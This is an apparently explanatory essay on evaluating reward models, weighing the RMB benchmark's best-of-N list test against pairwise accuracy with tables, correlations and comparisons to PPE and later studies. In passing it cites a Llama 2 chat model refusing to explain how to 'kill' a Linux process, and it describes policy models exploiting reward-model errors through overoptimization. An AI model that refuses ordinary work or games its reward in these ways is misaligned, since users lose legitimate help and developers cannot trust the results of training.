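# Best-of-N evaluation of reward models: the argument of Enyu Zhou and co-authors

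## Two ways to test a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers as a stand-in for human preference. Developers use the scores to train chatbots and to choose among candidate answers, so a flawed reward model leads to flawed answers. The usual test gives a reward model pairs of answers and counts how often it scores the better one higher. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) added a second test, in which a reward model has to pick the best of several answers. They argued that this test predicts more reliably than the usual test how well a reward model will align a language model with what people want.

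### What a reward model does

Reward models are important because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, the language model, now called the policy model, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

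RLHF is now one stage of a longer training process. For mathematics or code, where a program can check the result, developers can reward correct answers directly. They use reward models for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and presentation. Wang (2025), in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, expected reward models to stay in use for this reason and cited the technical reports of Gemini 2.5, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V3.

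To train a reward model, developers show people a prompt (a question or request) with two answers and record which answer they prefer. They take a copy of a language model, replace its last layer so that it outputs a single number r, and fit it to the recorded choices. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a probability:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

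Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the choices people made. The probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first answer leads by one point and 95% when it leads by three. A model that gives each answer one number is a discriminative reward model. A generative reward model is a language model that developers prompt to compare two answers in words and name the better one.

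Developers can train a policy model on human preferences in several ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) follows the three steps above, with the policy model writing fresh answers throughout training and the reward model scoring each one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains the policy model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, making each preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one than it was at the start of training.

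Best-of-N sampling involves no training. The policy model writes N answers to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measure success as the average true quality of the top-scoring answer. A larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a good answer, but also more likely to contain a bad one with a feature that the reward model overrates. Pushing answers towards a high score until their true quality falls is called overoptimization, and PPO is prone to it too.

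Developers ultimately care about downstream performance, meaning how good a policy model's answers are once they have used the reward model to select those answers or train the policy model. Measuring it directly means training a new language model for every candidate reward model and evaluating the result, which Frick and colleagues call "prohibitively expensive". Best-of-N sampling avoids the training, but somebody still has to judge the selected answers, and Zhou and colleagues point out that this judging must be repeated whenever the reward model or the policy model changes. A fixed set of labelled answers takes little effort to reuse, but its value depends on whether reward models that do well on it also do well downstream.

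### Accuracy on pairs

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer labelled better. For years developers computed it on preference data held back from training. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note that disagreement among the human labellers capped accuracy on such data at 60% to 70%. They built the first public benchmark for reward models to replace that data.

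RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, so random guessing scores 50%. Of these prompts, 358 cover ordinary chat, 456 harder chat, 740 safety and 1,431 reasoning. Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs with a subtle but checkable difference. In the coding pairs, for example, the rejected answer is a program with a bug. Many of the safety pairs set a refusal against a harmful reply. In others, the prompt only sounds dangerous, and the correct choice is the answer that helps.

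By Wang's account, the benchmark's leaderboard grew to more than 100 models, and the best score rose from 86% in March 2024 to over 95% that December. Wang suspects that errors in the labels limit scores to about 95%, which would make further gains meaningless. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. In most of its categories, a reward model must rank one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25%. This is close to the kind of test that Zhou and colleagues proposed the year before.

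### The objection to pairs

The worry behind that proposal predates RewardBench. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) called it objective mismatch, a term from a branch of robotics and control research in which a program learns to predict its surroundings and then plans with those predictions. The most accurate predictor does not always yield the best plans. RLHF has a similar structure with more parts. Developers train the reward model to agree with recorded preferences, and on held-out data the agreement typically peaks at 60–75%. They then train the policy model to earn high scores from the reward model, and evaluate the policy model by another standard, such as users' opinions. Lambert and Calandra stress that nobody had proved that these three measures rise together.

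Their evidence consists of symptoms of the mismatch, such as a Llama 2 chat model's refusal to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a running program. The paper argues a position and reports no experiment that measures the size of the mismatch. It calls for checks of consistency, calibration and resistance to adversarial inputs, but does not otherwise say what a better test would look like. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the related point that a good policy model often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model.

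Zhou and colleagues suggest two reasons why scores on existing benchmarks might fail to match downstream performance. The test data may cover too few kinds of situation. Pairwise accuracy may also measure the wrong skill, since the role of a reward model is "to reward high-quality responses rather than merely determining binary preferences". In their conference slides, the group, from Fudan NLP Lab, write this second reason as an inequality between the two tasks. On this second point, the RMB paper cites *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), in which Lambert, Gilbert and Zick wanted researchers to evaluate reward models "in a manner analogous to their use". Zhou and colleagues added the sharper contrast between rewarding good answers and settling binary choices.

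Suppose a policy model writes five answers whose true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, E. One reward model ranks them E, A, B, C, D, and another ranks them A, E, C, B, D. The first misorders the four pairs that contain E, and the second misorders B–C, B–E, C–E and D–E. Each gets the other six of the ten pairs right, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 60%. But in best-of-N sampling with these five answers, the first selects E, the worst, and the second selects A, the best.

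Only the four pairs containing A determine whether A ranks first. The second reward model gets all four right, while the first gets one wrong and so fails to rank A first. Pairwise accuracy, however, weights all ten pairs equally.

This example shows that the two measures can disagree, though experiments are needed to find out how much they do so for real reward models. The example also makes the second reward model look slightly better than it is, because PPO learns from the score of every answer the policy model writes, and a reward model that ranks E second would encourage more answers like E.

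### How Zhou and colleagues built RMB

RMB addresses both suspected causes by using a wide range of prompts and by testing on lists as well as pairs. Zhou and colleagues took most of the prompts from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. They kept short conversations, in English except for translation tasks, and removed near-duplicates. Language models and human checkers then sorted the prompts into 37 helpfulness scenarios, which fall under 12 tasks such as coding, summarization and role play, and 12 harmlessness scenarios, such as privacy, hate and self-harm. The authors also dropped easy prompts, which were helpfulness prompts that the small model Vicuna-7B already answered well and harmlessness prompts that an early Mistral model already answered safely.

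Fourteen language models wrote the answers, twelve for each of the two goals. They ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini down to models with a few billion parameters. GPT-4 graded each answer by first listing up to five key features that a good answer to that prompt should have, then scoring the answer from 1 to 5, with half points allowed, according to how many of the features it found. Harmlessness scores depended on more than whether the model refused. For example, when a prompt asked for an ex-partner's new address, GPT-4o mini's bare refusal scored lower than an answer from Gemini 1.5 Pro that urged respect for the ex-partner's privacy and described legitimate channels for matters such as shared children.

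The authors used these scores to make pairs and lists. A pair is two answers to the same prompt with different scores less than 2.5 points apart, which excludes the most obvious cases. A list is a winner and at least two losers that scored lower. A prompt can have several winners, so the winner of a list need not be the best answer to that prompt. In the five-answer example, C could be the winner of a list with D and E as the losers.

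| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 2,134 | 1,021 |
| Pairs | 10,067 | 7,064 |
| Lists | 2,109 | 1,677 |
| GPT-4's agreement with human annotators | 75.4% | 78.0% |
| Annotators' agreement with each other | 70% | 86% |

The sizes come from the paper's appendix, where the pairs add up to 17,131 and the prompts to 3,155. The main text gives over 18,000 pairs and 3,197 prompts. These differences are too small to affect the argument.

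The lists only partly resemble best-of-N sampling. Charts in the version that Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR show lists with two to five losing answers, and no pairs in which both answers come from the same model. In best-of-N sampling, all the candidates normally come from one policy model, and there may be many more of them. Frick and colleagues, for example, drew 32 answers per prompt from a single model. Answers from one model tend to be more alike, so a reward model that can tell a strong model's answer from a weak model's may still struggle to rank several answers from the same model.

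### The two formulas

Both tests rest on one function. Let g(a, b) equal 1 if the reward model places answer a above answer b, and 0 if it does not. A discriminative reward model does so by giving a the higher score, a generative one by naming a as the better answer. For N pairs,

Pairwise accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ g(chosenᵢ, rejectedᵢ)

which is the number of correct choices divided by the number of pairs. For M lists,

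List accuracy = (1/M) × Σᵢ Πⱼ g(winnerᵢ, loserᵢⱼ)

The symbol Π means that the results for all the losers in a list are multiplied. If the winner beats every loser, the product is 1 × 1 × … × 1 = 1 and the reward model passes the list. A single defeat makes the product 0, and the model fails the list. The order of the losers among themselves has no effect. If A is the winner and B, C, D and E are the losers, the reward model that ranked E first gets 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, while the one that ranked A first gets 1.

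A reward model therefore gets no credit for partial success, and guessing works much less often than it does on pairs. A discriminative reward model that assigned random scores would pass one list in three when there are two losers and one in six when there are five. A generative reward model compares the winner with each loser separately, so random guessing would pass only one list in four with two losers and one in 32 with five. Unlike numerical scores, its verdicts may also fail to form a consistent ranking. Low list scores for the two kinds of reward model are therefore not strictly comparable.

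### What wrong labels do to a list

The same multiplication applies to the labels. To check GPT-4's grading, Zhou and colleagues had three student annotators compare the answers in a random sample of pairs, with no ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. A list is labelled correctly only if the winner is truly better than every loser. If errors were independent across comparisons, a helpfulness list with two losers would be entirely right 57% of the time (0.754 squared), and one with five losers only 24% of the time. For harmlessness, the figures would be 61% and 29%.

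These figures are probably too pessimistic. All the comparisons in a list share one winner, and GPT-4 gave each answer a single score, so errors tend to cluster in the same lists and leave more of the other lists free of errors. Zhou and co-authors also state the 2.5-point limit for pairs only, so lists may include wider score gaps, where errors are less likely. The human annotators are also an imperfect standard. On helpfulness they agreed with each other only 70% of the time, less often than GPT-4 agreed with them, which suggests that many of the disputed pairs have no clear winner. On a separate set of comparisons where all three annotators agreed, GPT-4's grading matched theirs 84.7% of the time for helpfulness and 97.6% for harmlessness.

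A reward model that always ranked answers correctly would still fail every list whose label is wrong, and wrong labels affect the list test more than the pair test. Random errors would mostly lower every reward model's score and blur the differences between them. Systematic errors are a bigger problem. Wang objects that RMB takes its labels from GPT-4 alone, which favours models related to GPT-4 and reward models trained on its judgments. Such a model can pass a list because it gives high scores to the same styles as GPT-4, even where people would have chosen another answer, and adding more lists labelled the same way would not remove the advantage.

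## The evidence that the list test predicts better alignment

Zhou and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for the list test, but only the second bears directly on prediction. First, they ran 19 reward models through both tests and found that lists are harder than pairs and spread the scores more widely. Second, they had reward models select answers from several policy models and checked which benchmark's ranking best matched the quality of the selected answers.

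### Nineteen reward models on both tests

Eight of the 19 models are discriminative reward models, which Zhou and colleagues chose for their popularity and their place on the RewardBench leaderboard. The other 11 are language models used as generative reward models, including two Skywork "critics" trained to compare answers. The table gives the share of lists each model passed and the share of pairs it got right. The overall score is the average of the four columns before it.

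| Reward model | Type | Helpfulness, lists | Helpfulness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | generative | 0.639 | 0.815 | 0.682 | 0.814 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2-72B | generative | 0.645 | 0.810 | 0.649 | 0.789 | 0.723 |
| Starling-RM-34B | discriminative | 0.604 | 0.774 | 0.674 | 0.795 | 0.712 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | generative | 0.705 | 0.838 | 0.518 | 0.764 | 0.706 |
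| Mistral Large | generative | 0.678 | 0.817 | 0.583 | 0.725 | 0.701 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B | discriminative | 0.627 | 0.781 | 0.603 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | generative | 0.648 | 0.811 | 0.558 | 0.739 | 0.689 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | discriminative | 0.679 | 0.818 | 0.543 | 0.693 | 0.683 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | discriminative | 0.626 | 0.782 | 0.563 | 0.712 | 0.671 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | generative | 0.640 | 0.753 | 0.614 | 0.614 | 0.655 |
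| ArmoRM-8B | discriminative | 0.636 | 0.787 | 0.497 | 0.663 | 0.646 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | discriminative | 0.585 | 0.763 | 0.499 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | generative | 0.600 | 0.725 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.620 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B | discriminative | 0.472 | 0.653 | 0.561 | 0.721 | 0.602 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | generative | 0.480 | 0.706 | 0.491 | 0.671 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | generative | 0.536 | 0.763 | 0.299 | 0.661 | 0.565 |
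| Llama 3.1 8B | generative | 0.365 | 0.675 | 0.267 | 0.653 | 0.490 |
| Tulu-2.5-13B | discriminative | 0.355 | 0.562 | 0.351 | 0.545 | 0.453 |
| Llama 2 70B | generative | 0.289 | 0.613 | 0.249 | 0.602 | 0.438 |

Starling-RM-34B has the best overall score of the discriminative models. It ranks fifth of the eight on helpfulness and first on harmlessness in both the pair test and the list test, although its developers trained it on rankings of several answers, which one might expect to raise its rank on lists.

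Among ten of the strongest models, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of −0.57 between the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings, and concluded that the two goals conflict. Some of the negative correlation probably comes from looking only at strong models, since a model that is weak on one goal can be in that group only if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 models, the correlation between the list rankings for the two goals is about +0.55. Individual models can still do much better on one goal than the other, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet does.

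Two entries in the table look like mistakes. Each Skywork critic has exactly the same harmlessness score on lists as on pairs, but in the appendix, which breaks the results down by type of harm, both critics score about 0.6 on lists and 0.8 on pairs. Somebody probably copied the list score into the pair column. Zhou and colleagues took these entries as a sign that critics are better at lists than at pairs. The entries also explain most of the reported disagreement between the two tests on harmlessness. Across all 19 models, the list and pair rankings correlate at 0.93 for helpfulness and 0.65 for harmlessness, but the harmlessness correlation is 0.91 without the two critics.

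The appendix's list scores for separate helpfulness tasks have a different fault. Every model's coding score equals its overall helpfulness score, and some scores are impossible. For example, Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B has 0.609 on classification, a task with 31 lists, but 18 passes would give 0.581 and 19 would give 0.613. The scores are consistent with running totals, in which each task's score includes results from the tasks before it. If so, the overall scores are correct, but the models look more consistent across tasks than they are.

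### Why list scores are lower and more spread out

Scores are on average 17.5 percentage points lower on lists than on pairs, and they vary more between models. The standard deviation is 0.121 on lists against 0.076 on pairs for helpfulness, and 0.132 against 0.069 for harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues count both the greater difficulty and the wider spread in favour of lists.

Much of this follows from the scoring rule. If a reward model wins each comparison with probability p, and the comparisons are independent, it passes a list with two losers with probability p². For helpfulness, the mean pairwise accuracy is 0.75, whose square is 0.56, close to the mean list score of 0.57. Squaring also widens the gap between scores of 0.80 and 0.70 from ten points to fifteen, since their squares are 0.64 and 0.49. Squaring all 19 pairwise scores raises their standard deviation from 0.076 to 0.108, which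 accounts for most of the increase to 0.121.

Squaring the pair scores doesn't change how they rank the models, and Spearman correlation depends only on rank. So to the extent that list scores behave like squared pair scores, they predict downstream rankings exactly as well as pair scores do. List scores can predict better only if they rank the models differently.

The rest of the extra spread comes mainly from generative models. All eight discriminative models score slightly higher on helpfulness lists than the square of their pairwise accuracy. This is expected when each answer has a single score, because a winner with a high score tends to beat all the losers at once. Seven of the eleven generative models score lower than the square. The shortfall is largest for Llama 3.1 8B, which passes 37% of lists, compared with the 46% that squaring would give. Its score also depends heavily on the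 prompt, rising to 47% when Zhou and colleagues told it to think step by step.

The list test spreads models' scores more widely, but it may not separate models more reliably, because its scores are also noisier. RMB has almost five times as many helpfulness pairs as lists. If every item were independent, the standard error of a typical score would be about 0.004 on pairs and 0.011 on lists, so the spread between models would be about 18 times the standard error on pairs and 11 times on lists. But several pairs often share a prompt, so 18 is too high. If each prompt counted only once, the figure for pairs would drop to about 8. The true figure for pairs is between 8 and 18, so it could be higher or lower than the figure for lists.

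### The selection experiment

In the selection experiment, Zhou and colleagues used each discriminative reward model for best-of-N sampling with N = 5 on questions from four outside benchmarks. Each reward model's downstream score came from the benchmarks' grades for the answers it selected.

MixEval combines questions from 18 tests with known correct answers, and MixEval-Hard is its difficult subset. Arena-Hard consists of demanding requests from real users. AdvBench tests whether a model stays safe under adversarial attack.

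The answers for MixEval and AdvBench came from two small models, Yi-1.5-6B and ChatGLM3-6B, and from a mixed group of five small models that wrote one answer each. Those for MixEval-Hard and Arena-Hard came from three large models, DeepSeek-V2.5, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Large. That makes twelve combinations of benchmark and answer source. Zhou and co-authors matched models to benchmarks by difficulty because a poor match can leave the five answers too similar in quality to tell apart.

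Zhou and co-authors did not mix answers from different large models because they had noticed that a reward model tended to favour one particular model's answers when they did. The same tendency could raise some scores on RMB's mixed lists without helping a reward model choose among answers from a single model.

For each combination, Zhou and colleagues ranked the reward models by downstream score and compared this ranking with the rankings from RMB's lists, RMB's pairs and RewardBench. The first version of the paper gives the formula that Zhou and colleagues used for the Spearman correlation:

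ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of reward models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1.

The results appear in a bar chart with three bars for each combination, on an axis from −0.4 to 0.8. The chart has no printed values, and no table supplies them. Zhou and colleagues drew three conclusions:

- RMB's scores correlate positively with downstream performance across the benchmarks and policy models.
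- Lists "generally" correlate better than pairs, so they have "the potential to be a superior method".
- RewardBench correlates poorly.

The conference slides from Fudan NLP Lab repeat all three. The word "generally" implies that pairs did at least as well in some combinations.

### How much lists and pairs can differ

The leaderboard makes it possible to work out how large the advantage of lists over pairs can be. The calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that all eight discriminative models took part in the experiment. Zhou and colleagues do not give the number, though they write that "each discriminative reward model" selected answers. The eight models rank as follows:

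| Reward model | Helpfulness, lists | Helpfulness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Tulu-2.5-13B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

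For each goal, the two tests produce the same ranking except that the models in third and fourth place are swapped. For helpfulness, these models are Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B, which scores 0.627 on lists and 0.781 on pairs, and InternLM2-7B-Reward, which scores 0.626 on lists and 0.782 on pairs.

Suppose that Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B has downstream rank a and InternLM2-7B-Reward has downstream rank b. The other six models add the same amount to Σd² under both tests. These two add (a − 3)² + (b − 4)² under lists and (a − 4)² + (b − 3)² under pairs. Subtracting the list total from the pair total leaves 2(b − a). With eight models, n(n² − 1) is 504, so

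ρ(lists) − ρ(pairs) = 6 × 2(b − a) / 504 = (b − a) / 42

The difference b − a is at most 7, when one model ranks first downstream and the other last, so the two correlations can differ by at most 7/42, or 1/6. The correlations differ by 0.02 if the two models are neighbours downstream, and by 0.07 on average if their downstream ranks are random. The same limits apply to harmlessness, where the swapped models are InternLM2-7B-Reward and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B.

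Whether the list test predicts a helpfulness result better than the pairwise test therefore depends entirely on whether Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B selected better answers than InternLM2-7B-Reward. The list test could be the better predictor on several benchmarks just because Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B is the somewhat better model, and each additional benchmark with that result would add little evidence about the tests.

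With only six reward models, including the two that swap places, the limit would be 0.29. If either of those two were missing, lists and pairs would have identical correlations. A gap of more than 1/6 between the list and pair bars in the paper's chart would therefore mean that Zhou and co-authors used a different set of models or different scores.

The order of the two models is also fragile. A gap of 0.001 on lists amounts to about two lists out of 2,109, far less than the sampling error. Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues reverses the order. They had two language models of about 70 billion parameters compare every pair ten times each, and gave more weight to items on which the 20 verdicts agreed. With this weighting, InternLM2-7B-Reward leads on lists by 0.660 to 0.659, and the list ranking of all eight models becomes identical to the original pair ranking. Weighting the pairs in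 the same way moves ArmoRM-8B from second place to fifth, a bigger change than switching from pairs to lists produces. Zhou and colleagues reported that the weighting did not improve the match with downstream performance.

### How uncertain a correlation over eight models is

Even a single correlation over eight models is very imprecise. If two rankings of eight models were unrelated, their Spearman correlation would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.38. A correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. By a standard approximation, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.9.

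The twelve combinations of benchmark and answer source are not independent experiments, because they all use the same reward models. If RMB's labels overrate a model, that model can lower the correlation in every combination. Testing more questions would make each model's downstream score more accurate, but finding out whether the pattern holds for reward models in general would require testing more models.

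A later study by Malik and colleagues compared scores on RewardBench 2, which also consists mostly of lists, with downstream results for 113 reward models. They found that the benchmark strongly predicts performance in best-of-N sampling. With 113 models, the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.5 would run only from about 0.35 to 0.63. This finding supports the view that a test of picking the best answer can predict how well a reward model selects answers, but it doesn't show whether the same answers arranged in pairs would predict this less well.

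### RMB against RewardBench

The 1/6 limit does not apply to the claim that RMB predicts alignment better than RewardBench does, because RewardBench can rank the eight models in a very different order. If RMB's correlation were consistently positive and RewardBench's were poor, the difference would be much larger than any possible between lists and pairs with eight models.

The list format could explain little of that difference, however. If RMB's pair ranking is almost the same as its list ranking, RMB's pairs must also do much better than RewardBench. The advantage would then have to come from another feature of RMB, such as its prompts from real users, wider range of situations or labels. The authors suspect that older benchmarks cover too few kinds of situation and that pairs measure the wrong skill. This explanation fits the first suspicion better than the second.

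Two features of the experiment may exaggerate RMB's advantage over RewardBench. First, Zhou and co-authors chose the discriminative models partly for their RewardBench results, and when models all do well on a benchmark, their scores tend to be close and their order depends more on chance. Second, GPT-4 labelled RMB's answers, and a GPT-4 model is also the standard judge on Arena-Hard, so a reward model whose preferences match GPT-4's could do well on both. This is less of a concern for MixEval because its questions have known correct answers. RMB's advantage is therefore plausible, but eight reward models are too few to establish its size.

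### What the experiment left out

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their experiment. They did not train a policy model with PPO, because reinforcement learning is slow and unstable. They also left out generative reward models, because selecting answers with them takes a lot of AI feedback, and biases in that feedback could accumulate. With five answers, a generative model would have to make ten pairwise comparisons, while a discriminative model only has to score each answer once.

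The experiment left out the generative models, some of which rank very differently on the two tests and could have shown much more clearly which ranking to trust. On helpfulness, Skywork-Critic-70B comes sixth of the 19 on lists but thirteenth on pairs. On harmlessness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes twelfth on lists but fourth on pairs. Four of the five models with the highest overall scores are also generative, so the experiment did not check them.

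Without PPO, the experiment compares one selection task with another, so some advantage for lists would be unsurprising even if pairs predicted training results equally well. Only experiments that train a policy model can show whether lists predict those results better.

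## The case that accuracy on pairs predicts as well

Researchers in two other studies from October 2024, the month RMB appeared, trained policy models, which Zhou and colleagues had not done. Frick and colleagues used DPO and found that pairwise accuracy predicted people's opinion of the trained models better than any other measure they tried. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used best-of-N sampling and PPO. They found that a test with several answers per prompt predicts slightly better than one with a single pair, but that it hardly matters whether the score covers all the pairs or only the top choice.

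### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from two kinds of data. The human-preference part holds 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts from five established tests, including tests of mathematics and coding, whose answers a program can check. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from a single language model, some right and some wrong.

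One experiment tested which scores predict downstream performance by using nine popular reward models to create training data for the same policy model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the answer it scored highest became the preferred answer, and an answer from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one. DPO then produced nine versions of the policy model that differed only in the reward model used. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on these versions and three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which.

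| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Accuracy on correctness | Arena score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
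| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The policy model scored 1178 before training, so four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. The best version scored 44 points above the worst, so it would win about 56% of votes between the two.

Pairwise accuracy on the human-preference data was the best predictor of the Arena score. On the correctness data, Frick and colleagues compared pairs with selection directly. To measure selection, they drew K of the 32 answers, let the reward model pick one and recorded how often the pick was correct, for every K up to 32. To measure pairwise accuracy, they took five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They also rescaled the scores for each prompt and computed the AUC (area under the curve), which is a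 form of pairwise accuracy because it is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Both AUC and accuracy on the five pairs correlated more strongly with the Arena scores than the best-of-K scores did.

This is the finding most at odds with Zhou and colleagues' argument, but it may be specific to DPO. Frick and colleagues write that the information in the best-of-K scores "may not prove relevant in DPO", because the policy model learns from a fixed set of answers and has less opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes. They suggest best-of-K scores could be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization. Their training data also favours accuracy on pairs as a predictor. Every preferred answer was a best-of-16 choice, but the rejected answer could come from anywhere in the ranking, so the reward model's whole ranking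 affected what the policy model learned.

The human-preference data has only two answers per prompt, so the experiment could not show whether longer lists of answers from the same kind of data would have predicted the votes even better.

### How firm the 0.77 correlation is

Frick and colleagues report that their evaluations reach a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with downstream performance. Pearson correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation is about 0.2 to 0.95.

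The human-preference accuracies in the table correlate with the Arena scores at 0.71, but much of that correlation depends on the two Athene models. Without them it falls to 0.28, so accuracy is a weak predictor of which of the other seven reward models will train the best policy model. Four of the paper's nine authors helped to develop the Athene models, but voting was blind, so their connection could not have affected the votes.

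Five of the nine reward models are also on RMB's leaderboard. Two of them, InternLM2-7B-Reward and Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B, swap places between RMB's list and pair rankings for helpfulness. InternLM2-7B-Reward ranks higher on pairs, and it produced the better policy model by 28 points, well outside the margins of error. Across the five models, the Spearman correlation with the Arena scores is 0.87 for RMB's pairs and 0.67 for its lists. That difference comes entirely from the swap between these two models, which are nearly tied on RMB, so it is very weak evidence for pairs.

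RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores, but this result concerns only the order of the top models, because Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench. Later data from Malik and colleagues fit this reading. In those data, RewardBench and PPE's human-preference data agree on which reward models are bad, but much less on which good one is best. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, scores on the two benchmarks correlate at 0.94, but at only 0.26 when the three weak models are left out.

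Malik and colleagues also object that human votes are subjective. They add that PPE's correctness questions risk contamination because they come from tests that developers use to evaluate finished language models. PPE's results give some support to the first objection. A baseline that favours longer answers agrees with 59.8% of the human votes, a higher share than three of the nine reward models reach.

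### Ten reward models and a known truth

Wen and colleagues wanted to measure how much a flawed reward model costs. They call this cost policy regret: the gap between the policy model that developers get by optimizing for the reward model and the best one they could have got by optimizing for the true reward. With J for the average true reward of a policy model's answers,

Regret = (J_best − J) / (J_best − J_worst)

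where J_best and J_worst are the highest and lowest values that any policy model can reach within a fixed distance of the starting model. Regret is 0 for the best possible outcome and 1 for the worst. Nobody can find the best possible policy model exactly, so Wen and colleagues computed a substitute, the normalised drop ratio:

NDR = (J_proxy − J_start) / (J_truth − J_start)

J_proxy comes from optimizing for the reward model under test, and J_truth from optimizing for the true reward with the same settings. For example, the starting model might average a true reward of 2, which rises to 6 after optimizing for the true reward but only to 5 after optimizing for the reward model. The ratio is then 3/4, so a quarter of the possible gain is lost. The correlations "with regret" that Wen and colleagues report are positive because they are correlations with this ratio, which is high when regret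 is low.

True human preferences are not available as a formula, so the authors used reward models as stand-ins. They trained ten on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each in turn as the truth and tested the other nine against it, giving 90 combinations. The policy model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and best-of-N sampling chose from 1,280 answers per prompt.

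On RewardBench's own pairs, accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.753 with the ratio under best-of-N sampling and 0.610 under PPO. Wen and colleagues describe the relationship as weak, because reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret, and some caused much more overoptimization than others. The PPO figure is also unstable. They report 0.484 in an appendix for what appears to be the same experiment, and 0.669 when they added a moderate penalty for moving away from the starting model.

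### More answers or a different score

Wen and colleagues then collected five answers per prompt and compared several ways of scoring them. Their best-of-five score looks only at the answer that the reward model ranks first:

Best-of-five = (true reward of the chosen answer − average) / (highest true reward − average)

If the five answers have true rewards of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, choosing the best scores 1, choosing the second-best scores 0.5 and choosing the worst scores −1. RMB's rule, with the best answer as the winner and the others as losers, would give 1 for the best choice and 0 for any other.

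| Score | Correlation under best-of-N | Correlation under PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one pair per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Accuracy, all ten pairs from five answers | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Best-of-five | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |

The margins show how much the correlations varied across 64 draws of the test answers. They do not cover the uncertainty from using only ten reward models.

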